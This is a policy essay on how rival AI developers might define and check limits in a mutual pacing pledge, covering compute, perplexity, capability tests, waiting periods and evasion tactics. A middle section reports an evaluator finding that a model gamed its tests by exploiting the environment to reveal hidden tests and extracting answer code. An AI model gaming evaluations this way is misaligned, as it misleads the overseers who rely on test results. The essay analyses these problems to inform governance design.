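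In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agree that compute is imperfect and that compute thresholds are not sufficient on their own, but call them the best current tool for identifying potentially risky models and triggering further scrutiny. They think regulators can use both compute and capability thresholds, so they reject the debate over which is better.

Heim and Koessler have the better argument if compute serves as a first filter. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer does some extra paperwork and the regulator can examine the model itself. Under a reciprocal pledge, crossing the limit releases the other side from its promise, without any further examination unless the parties add that step. Hooker's objection is therefore more serious for a pledge than for regulation. Compute still has the advantage that two rivals who disagree completely about a model's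 danger can agree on how many operations went into it.

Heim and Koessler also recommend research on "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. In principle, this would correct for better algorithms. But suppose A and B set a limit of 10²⁷ in this measure, and a year later B trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B has used 9 × 10²⁶ if efficiency has tripled, which is within the limit, but 1.8 × 10²⁷ if it has improved sixfold, which is well over. Both rates are plausible on current evidence, so the parties would be giving up raw training compute, the only quantity they could count reliably, for one they could not.

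### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The parties could keep ordinary FLOP as their measure and lower the limit every year to offset better algorithms, but they would have to agree on the rate of decline in advance. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP that falls threefold a year is 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years, while one that falls tenfold a year is 10²⁵. If the limit falls threefold a year but efficiency improves sixfold, the permitted capability still grows as if compute were doubling every year. If the limit falls faster than efficiency improves, the parties have to build weaker models than they agreed to at the start.

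A falling limit can also turn a compliant party into a violator. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and falls threefold a year in quarterly steps. B has 100,000 chips, which together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a month, and it starts a nine-month run that will use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B's plan is within the limit when the run starts.

| Months since B started | B's total so far (10²⁶ FLOP) | Limit (10²⁶ FLOP) |
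|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.4 |

B exceeds the limit in the sixth month without changing anything it does. B's managers may believe that the limit in force when the run began applies to the whole run, while A's managers may believe that the current limit always applies. A would then see a breach too large to be a measurement error, and B would think A had invented a violation.

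The parties could avoid this dispute by agreeing that the limit in force when a training run starts applies to the whole run. But then they would need to establish when each run started, and each party would have a reason to begin its largest runs just before a reduction. They could also announce reductions a year ahead, which would give developers time to plan but would leave the limit a year behind advances in algorithms.

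A council could instead change the limit as evidence arrives. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body may change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A run could therefore become illegal one month and legal again the next because one government withheld its approval. A party that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it but may resume it with the body's approval, which softens the consequences.

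A duty to update a compute threshold does not ensure that the threshold changes. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still has the original 10²⁵. The Act also does not specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs produce capable models, but a regulator that wants to examine only the most advanced models might raise it as training runs grow.

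Lowering the limits would also mean monitoring smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues observe that if efficiency improves threefold a year, the smallest cluster that governments must monitor shrinks threefold a year too. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. People who had legally bought a few chips would come under the agreement without having done anything new.

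Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes frontier AI more capable, so that better algorithms don't force the limit down. The agreement would then depend on what researchers do as well as on how chips are used. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on them. A government could easily mistake permitted work on a medical model for forbidden work on a general one, because both may use the same mathematics.

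AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the share of compute that a company may spend on developing AI. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. This restricts experiments too, unlike a limit on single training runs. A company could get around this limit by paying an outside firm to generate synthetic data for it, so the proposal would also prohibit buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data.

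But a fixed share still lets the amount of compute grow. A company that builds four times as many data centres can use four times as much compute for development while keeping to its 5%, and better algorithms let it achieve more with each operation. AI Futures Project would let the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares in response, so companies would again have to follow a changing limit.

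## Capability scores, perplexity and waiting periods as the agreed line

Rivals who do not want to keep revising a compute limit could instead limit what a model can do, how well it predicts text, or what a developer does with a new model. The limit they choose should track the danger they want to prevent, be hard to manipulate, and still make sense after a few years of progress. Each party should also be able to see whether the other has crossed it.

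### Capability tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually a score on agreed tests, above which a developer may not train or release a model. It relates to danger more directly than compute does, since two companies worried about automated hacking can test their models on hacking. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks in biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research. The proposal also uses revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers.

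A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't show that the ability is missing. The testers may have written poor instructions, allowed too little time or left out useful tools. Researchers call a model tested this way under-elicited. According to Pachocki at OpenAI, GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and the company later drew this ability out to create modern reasoning models. Early tests of GPT-4 would have missed much of what further work could draw out. A developer that wants to stay below a pledge's threshold also has little reason to help testers get the best out of its model.

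Scores can also depend heavily on how testers treat cheating. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

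GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it submitted code that exploited the test environment to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. The last two columns below show what would happen under a pledge with an illustrative limit of 24 or 100 hours.

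| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Above 24 hours? | Above 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | No | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | Yes | No |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI would therefore have kept or broken the pledge depending on a scoring convention. Agreeing on the convention in advance would help, but it would not settle every case. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours if cheating attempts are discarded. Both intervals include 24 hours, so METR could not have told whether the model was above or below that level under either convention.

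Neither extreme convention for scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, which would help its developer stay within the limit, while a model whose cheating counts as success gets credit for programming it didn't do. However, finding a way into a hidden test suite is itself a hacking skill, so a pledge about cyberattacks might have good reason to count it.

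METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A rival that accepted this conclusion would be relying partly on the tested company's own numbers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

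Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by GPT-4. Rivals would have to keep agreeing on harder tests and decide again where to set the limit each time.

### How perplexity works

Pachocki proposed perplexity partly because it has outlasted those benchmarks. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a model, researchers run it on a text it has not seen in training and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

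log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, as Raschka explains. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better predictions lower both numbers.

In his post of 22 November 2026, Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models. The middle columns below convert them, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

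| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

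The proposal is still far from a usable trigger. PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI gave slightly more detail, stating that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

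### What a perplexity limit would catch and miss

Perplexity improves when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, whom thezvi quotes, considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Perplexity can also be measured during pretraining, so a developer approaching the limit could stop.

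But the score's link to danger is known only in hindsight. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have told in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The score also has an unknown floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if the floor is 0.40. Near the floor, small differences in score could correspond to large differences in ability, and parties would find it hard to tell those score differences from measurement error.

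Perplexity also misses most of what happens after pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Compute has a similar weakness, since GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Google DeepMind researchers also object, PYMNTS reports, that a model with a low perplexity is not necessarily accurate.

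### Comparing two companies' scores

Two developers can get different perplexity scores for equally good predictions because their models use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into units. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, points out that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity.

Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-byte text equally well, so the sum in the formula is 800 for both before dividing by *N*. A's tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. B's splits it into 1,100, which gives 0.73. If the pledge forbids a log-perplexity below 0.75, A will conclude that B has broken it, although B's model predicts the text no better than A's.

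The parties can correct for this by dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies, and Taylor and McCoy have proposed a benchmark that uses a different adjustment for tokenizers.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own internal code, which rivals normally can't see. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. The sample is also small. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

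Microsoft has shown that companies can compare perplexity directly when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the text a special case.

A published score is also easy to manipulate. A developer trying to stay within a limit could make its model look worse by flattening the model's probabilities. The model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order, and the developer could reverse the change later. An honest developer's model could look better than it is if part of the test text had leaked into its training data, and this might set off a false alarm. An evaluator who can run the model and choose a secret text could catch the flattening and mostly avoid false alarms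 from leaked text.

Without such an evaluator, a rival has only what the company chooses to publish. Hindustan Times found no such figures from other laboratories when OpenAI released its own. thezvi urged Anthropic to do the same, but thought securities law might make this difficult, at least until the quiet period after its share offering ends on 14 December. A company's silence could therefore mean that its lawyers are cautious or that its score is over the limit.

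### Waiting periods

A pledge can restrict what the developer does with a model rather than the model itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company may use a new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and Anthropic may lengthen its own.

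These waits may have only a modest effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested them using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped pacing might provide an extra year or two. The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

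A rival cannot see from outside which model Anthropic's researchers use on a given day. Even with full access, it might disagree about what the work was for. Suppose that on its tenth day a new model fixes slow software to speed up a safety experiment, and the same software later speeds up the next pretraining run. A rival could sincerely call this capabilities research even if Anthropic sincerely considered it safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself.

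annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make the start of the wait checkable. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, the developer would send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. The clock would start when the auditor received the hash, and any change to the weights would produce a different one. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90.

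This proposal removes the dispute about purpose, because only safety testing would be allowed during the wait. But the auditor would need reliable records of which weights the company's computers had loaded, because the hash would not prove that the developer had left the checkpoint unused.

The parties would also have to decide which models must wait. In annawang's version, the rule applies when a checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's proposed law uses a similar condition, "significantly more capable". Both conditions again depend on measuring capability. If testers cannot tell whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270 hours, two companies may disagree about whether it has to wait.

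In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that developers be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This rule would be easier for outsiders to monitor because everyone can see whether a company has released a model, although not whether it is secretly using another. The rule would also give companies a reason to release models early, which could be dangerous if the models' safeguards against misuse were not ready.

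### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run to January also restricts conduct. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. He will extend it if he is not satisfied with safety progress by January.

Outsiders have one piece of evidence for the delay beyond the company's announcement. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the company did delay something. The prospectus gives rivals less reassurance about the future, because it states that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi reports.

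Starting a training run later doesn't guarantee that the model will be finished later. Suppose a run would take 26 weeks, but the developer starts six weeks late and uses 50% more chips. The run then takes a little over 17 weeks and finishes almost three weeks earlier than planned. A pledge to delay training would therefore also need to limit the size or speed of the run.

### Comparison with compute

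Crossing a compute threshold should remain the event that releases a rival from its promise, because outsiders can at least estimate a competitor's chips and electricity use. Perplexity is the most useful addition because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a compute count misses, but the same evaluator should test both parties' models on the same text. Capability tests are better for deciding which models need closer examination, because a wrong score does less damage there. Waiting periods make sense mainly between companies that already let evaluators inspect their internal records.

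| Agreed line | Relation to danger | Visibility to a rival | Resistance to manipulation | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirect; misses better methods and much of post-training | Partial; chips and power leave traces, but their use is unclear | Fairly good if the parties agree on what counts | Poor; better algorithms undermine a fixed limit |
| Capability tests | Most direct, but a low score can hide an ability | Low without an independent evaluator | Poor; scores depend on elicitation and the treatment of cheating | Poor; models outgrow the tests |
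| Perplexity | Indirect; covers pretraining only | Low without access to the base model | Poor if self-reported, better if an evaluator uses a secret text | Fairly good until scores approach the unknown floor |
| Waiting period | Indirect; slows the use of new models in AI research | Very low without internal records | Poor if the company decides what counts as safety work | Good for the number of days, poor for deciding which models must wait |

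## Staying just under a limit and crossing it in small steps

If two rivals agree to limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP, one of them may plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Designing an activity to fall just below an agreed limit is called threshold-hugging, and it keeps the pledge. A rival may instead break the pledge by going slightly over the limit, waiting for a reaction, and then going over by a little more. Such a series of steps, each too small to justify a response, is known as salami tactics. A rival that can only estimate the other side's compute may not be able to tell which tactic it is seeing.

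### Why conspicuous lines are easier to keep

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), that most commitments are ambiguous in their details. He thought adversaries could partly overcome this by choosing lines that both sides recognise without discussion. His main example, included in Isegoria's blog post of extracts from the book, *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), is the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War. "No gas" avoided the questions that a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised about how much, where, and whether only defenders could use it. Under a "some gas" rule, each side could only have guessed which version the other would accept.

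He made the same argument about nuclear weapons in the Korean War. If the limit is ten bombs, someone can ask why not eleven. Once a country has used one bomb on a special target, it can more easily justify bombing a second target that is almost as important. An all-or-none line is therefore easier to agree on and to defend, because the first violation is unmistakable.

Compute varies continuously, and nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁷ FLOP. Schelling accepted that arbitrary lines, such as lines of latitude, can work if they are on everybody's map. Round powers of ten are probably the nearest equivalent in AI. Laws already use 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so negotiators would probably think of those numbers first. A familiar number helps the two sides choose the same limit, but it doesn't make a run of 1.02 × 10²⁷ FLOP look like a serious violation of a 10²⁷ limit.

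The AI counterpart of "no gas" would be a promise to pretrain no new models for a fixed period. Even a small run would break it, so the parties would have much less to argue about. But Amodei, among others, rejects a complete stop, so developers are more likely to bargain over how much pretraining to allow.

Schelling's argument applies best to tacit bargains, in which each side has to propose terms through its actions. He thought that negotiators with plenty of time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Two AI developers could likewise write a long contract with exact definitions. But each would have to apply it to a rival whose conduct it could only partly observe, so a simple line would still have some advantage.

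### How small steps wear down a commitment

The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, according to *Salami Tactics* (2021). The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, which he cut off like slices of salami. Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands in the water, then wades. Each step differs little from the one before, but soon the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight.

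Crossing a limit in small steps works because no one enforces a commitment against every trivial violation. A country will not start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. A challenger can therefore overstep a little and see whether the other side objects. If it does, the challenger calls the violation an accident. Otherwise, the challenger continues and has a precedent for going further.

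Suppose B lets a training run reach 1.03 × 10²⁷ FLOP and blames a scheduling error. If A accepts the explanation, B may conclude that A tolerates overruns of 3%, and its next overrun may be 6%. But B may be telling the truth, and A has to respond to the same evidence either way. Schelling acknowledged that a border official may really not have received his orders, and that a truck blocking the road may have broken down.

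Retaliation against any single small violation looks disproportionate. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives A 3 points a round, while a collapsed pledge gives it 1. Suppose each violation by B permanently lowers A's payoff by 0.1 points a round, and A's only possible response is to abandon the pledge. After the first violation, A gets 2.9 points a round if it tolerates the violation and 1 if it doesn't. Tolerance remains the better choice until B has committed 20 violations, which together eliminate A's entire per-round gain from the pledge.

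A could avoid this by convincing B that it would abandon the pledge over the first small violation. Schelling doubted that a government could make such a threat believable, because its opponent would expect it to reconsider and allow one more chance. He suggested that a reputation for occasionally reacting unnecessarily might help. This is poor advice for an AI pledge, because if A sometimes retaliates against trivial or doubtful violations, an honest B will sooner or later see A break the pledge for no reason.

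This calculation leaves out another option for A, which is to exceed the limit by the same amount as B. If B has gone 3% over, A could go 3% over too. Isegoria quotes Schelling's observation that governments tend to respond in kind, for example by restricting the travel of diplomats when the other side has done so. The threat is believable because A loses little by carrying it out, and responding this way by mistake would do less damage than withdrawing fully by mistake.

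### Faits accomplis and grey areas

The political scientist Dan Altman argued in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) that when a rival draws a red line, states often look for weaknesses in it and take as much as they can without crossing it. They do this by fait accompli, which means making a gain unilaterally and leaving the other side to accept it or escalate. Scholars had mostly explained crises as contests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight.

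Altman listed every such seizure of territory since 1918. States gained land this way far more often than by threatening a rival until it handed the land over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Most territory is not ambiguous in this way, so states seem to seek out grey areas. Altman found that they could make gains there with less risk of war.

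Stronger threats do not solve this problem. In slides on his research, NSI (2018) warns that a state may credibly deter an open attack and still fail to deter a fait accompli, and that a clear declaration is "no panacea". NSI recommends tripwires, such as the Western troops in West Berlin, who stood in the way of any advance. But it adds that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation. Altman and Miller have since studied red lines against nuclear weapons programmes. Such a threat may be tied to enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice leaves a state different ways to advance. Iran, for example, exceeded the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal in steps after the United States left it.

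If AI developers behave like the states in this research, gaps in a pledge's definitions will matter at least as much as the threat of retaliation behind it. A company that fully believes its rival would retaliate for a 10²⁷ FLOP run could still do its extra training in a stage that the pledge does not count.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The naval treaties between the world wars show how a numerical limit affects honest parties. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty limited the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Each navy could build any number of cruisers displacing up to 10,000 tons.

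By then the US Navy had spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. It had decided that smaller cruisers weren't worth building, given the distances in the Pacific. *Treaty Cruiser* describes 10,000 tons as both an upper and a lower bound on later designs, and concludes that the treaty replaced the race in battleships with a race in cruisers. The first two American classes, Pensacola and Northampton, displaced just under 10,000 tons, and the Pensacolas carried ten 8-inch guns at 32 knots.

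None of this broke the treaty. A navy that built 7,000-ton cruisers to respect the treaty's spirit would have sent weaker ships against rivals that built to the limit. AI developers would face the same pressure. If two developers may each use 10²⁷ FLOP, one that stops at 5 × 10²⁶ gives up half its allowance and gets nothing in return.

The navies also had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. They chose "standard displacement", which counted the ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and provisions but not its fuel or reserve boiler water (Naval Gazing, 2018). This reduced the disadvantage of American ships relative to Italian ones. But no ship was ever loaded this way, so a rival could not check the figure by observing a ship at sea.

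Some navies used this uncertainty to cheat. Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating and names Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Japan declared these cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they were well over 10,000. From a distance, a foreign navy would have seen large, heavily armed cruisers whether they were built to the limit or over it.

### The A800 and H800 chips

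American controls on AI chips are a more recent example. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The rule applied to chips that both exceeded a performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This second measure, interconnect bandwidth, matters because training spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

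Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then produced two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, that were legal to export. They were based on the A100 and H100 and kept the processing speed that AI training needs, but had slower connections. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100.

A year later the government closed the gap. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that they had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. The new rule dropped the interconnect bandwidth test and instead scores each chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits. Chips that score at least 4,800 face the strictest controls. The H100, with 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit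 numbers, scores about 15,800. Officials said the rule would also cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

The strictest controls also apply to chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This makes it harder for a buyer to replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are equally powerful together. If a manufacturer divided a chip with a score of 4,800 and a density of 6 into three chips with a score of 1,600 each, their density would still be 6, so the rule would still apply. It would not apply to four chips with a score of 1,200 each. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the revised limits.

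Nvidia had offered a product that met the published limits, and the government responded by rewriting them to prevent "technical workarounds". Nvidia had not promised anyone restraint, so it broke no pledge, but the case shows how quickly people on the other side of a rule start to treat lawful design as evasion.

### Dividing a training run

An AI developer could stay under a pledge's limit by dividing a training run. It could stop just below the limit, save the weights, and later continue training from them under a new project name. It could also train several models separately and combine them, or move work into stages that the pledge may not count, such as generating synthetic data. Another option is to work through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres outside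 China.

The parties would have to decide when further training of an existing model counts as a new run. They might borrow the European one-third rule, which applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. The rule makes sense for that purpose, because thousands of companies make slight changes to existing models and would otherwise face paperwork meant for the original developer.

The same fraction, one third, would leave a large gap in a pledge with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose B trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of which is 3 × 10²⁶, and then trains it further in three rounds.

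| Stage | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Running total (10²⁶ FLOP) | Result if each stage is judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 9.0 | 9.0 | Below the limit |
| First further round | 2.9 | 11.9 | Less than a third of the original |
| Second further round | 2.9 | 14.8 | Less than a third of the original |
| Third further round | 2.9 | 17.7 | Less than a third of the original |

B's final model is trained with 77% more compute than the limit, though no stage broke the rule as B reads it. If the pledge set each round's allowance relative to all the training before it, the allowance would grow each time, and three rounds could bring total compute to about 2.1 × 10²⁷.

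B may not have meant to evade the limit. Continuing to train an old model is often cheaper than starting again, and B's managers may have decided on each round separately. Looking back over the year, A would see a model far above the limit and stages that each used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Why an honest party can look like a cheat

A developer that trains close to the compute limit makes false alarms more likely, even if it never splits a training run. Suppose A's estimates of B's training compute follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how often A would conclude that B had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP.

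| B's actual compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Chance that A's estimate is above the limit |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 2% |
| 8.0 | 9% |
| 9.0 | 25% |
| 9.9 | 47% |
| 11.0 (a breach) | 75% |

At 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B is keeping its promise, but A will accuse it almost half the time. A's evidence would look much the same if B were slightly over the limit.

A may also treat B's closeness to the limit as evidence of bad character. Suppose A thinks that one rival in 20 is a cheat and that every cheat would plan a run that looks just barely legal. If A believes that only one honest developer in five would go so close to the limit, learning that B planned a run of 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP raises the probability A assigns to B being a cheat from 5% to 21%. If A believes that nine honest developers in ten would do so, the probability rises only to 5.5%. The history of the treaty cruisers supports the second belief. The limit itself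 led navies to build up to it, so building that close revealed little about whether they would cheat.

### Drafting against evasion

Cumulative counting is the most direct remedy for divided runs and salami tactics. A pledge could count all the compute that has shaped a model since its first run, regardless of who ran it. Each new step would then count against the original limit. In the example above, B would break the pledge during its first further round, when the total passed 10²⁷.

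The naval powers made a similar change. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped each navy's total cruiser tonnage, and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the heavy cruiser allowance as 180,000 tons for the United States and 108,400 for Japan. The United States could therefore build 18 heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons, whereas the Washington treaty had set no maximum number. But a cap on total tonnage gives a navy more to gain from understating a ship's weight. A cruiser declared at 8,500 tons used up only that much of Japan's light cruiser allowance, even if it weighed more. An AI developer could likewise preserve part of its allowance by hiding a round of training, so cumulative counting needs an auditor who can trace which saved weights each model came from.

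A buffer zone works better for honest parties close to the limit. The developers could promise to stay below 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP but retaliate only if they estimate that the other side has used more than 10²⁷. With A's measurement error, an honest B at the edge of the buffer would face a 2% chance of a false alarm instead of 47%. However, honest developers would give up 30% of the compute they could otherwise use, and a cheat could go up to 10²⁷ and still have an even chance of avoiding a response.

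The buffer could instead be a zone in which training is allowed but has to be announced. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American chip rule does this for some exports of chips just below its strictest limits. The exporter must notify the government, which can then assess the risk. In an AI pledge, a developer planning a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would announce it beforehand and let an auditor check the count. Some developers would probably stop just below the notification threshold, but crossing it would only mean more paperwork. This is better than an empty buffer because it lets honest developers use their full allowance and show that they are within it.

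Purpose-based standards are meant to catch conduct that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its aim. Mondaq describes a "grey zone" in the 2023 chip rule for chips that fall below the new density threshold but "contravene the original intention of the rule". These chips may require notification and face restrictions later. The rule also exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. A regulator can apply such tests because it has the authority to decide what a product is for. Two rivals have no such authority over each other, and each will tend to suspect the other's purposes. A party to a pledge should therefore be able to demand an explanation when a rival appears to be defeating the purpose of the limit, but only the rival's breach of the numerical rule should release that party from its promise.

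Every clause added to prevent evasion also makes the limit less obvious. One company commenting on the 2022 chip rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. The agency disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. Two AI developers could close most of the gaps Altman describes with a long list of definitions and still, in good faith, interpret the list differently.

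Periodic revision lets the parties repair a definition after someone has found a way around it. The American government rewrote its chip rule within about a year, but it needed nobody else's consent. Naval powers took much longer. In February 1936, 14 years after the Washington treaty, Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers* reported that a conference in London was believed to have agreed to lower the cruiser maximum from 10,000 to 8,000 tons. The British Admiralty had always considered the higher figure excessive. In a reciprocal pledge, the developer that benefits from a gap would have to agree to close it, and it has an incentive to delay.

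If a stricter definition is announced in advance, AI developers could rush to finish training under the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the sudden start of its 2022 controls on similar grounds, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that a new definition also applies to any run still under way when one of them first proposes it, except runs already announced to the auditor.

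## What outsiders can learn about a rival's training runs

However well the parties define a limit, each still has to find out whether the other has kept to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- The developer produced its declared models in the way it claims.
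- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- Nothing undeclared runs in the data centres the verifier knows about.
- The developer has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A cheat would exploit whichever of these the verifier checks worst, so strong evidence about three doesn't make up for weak evidence about the fourth.

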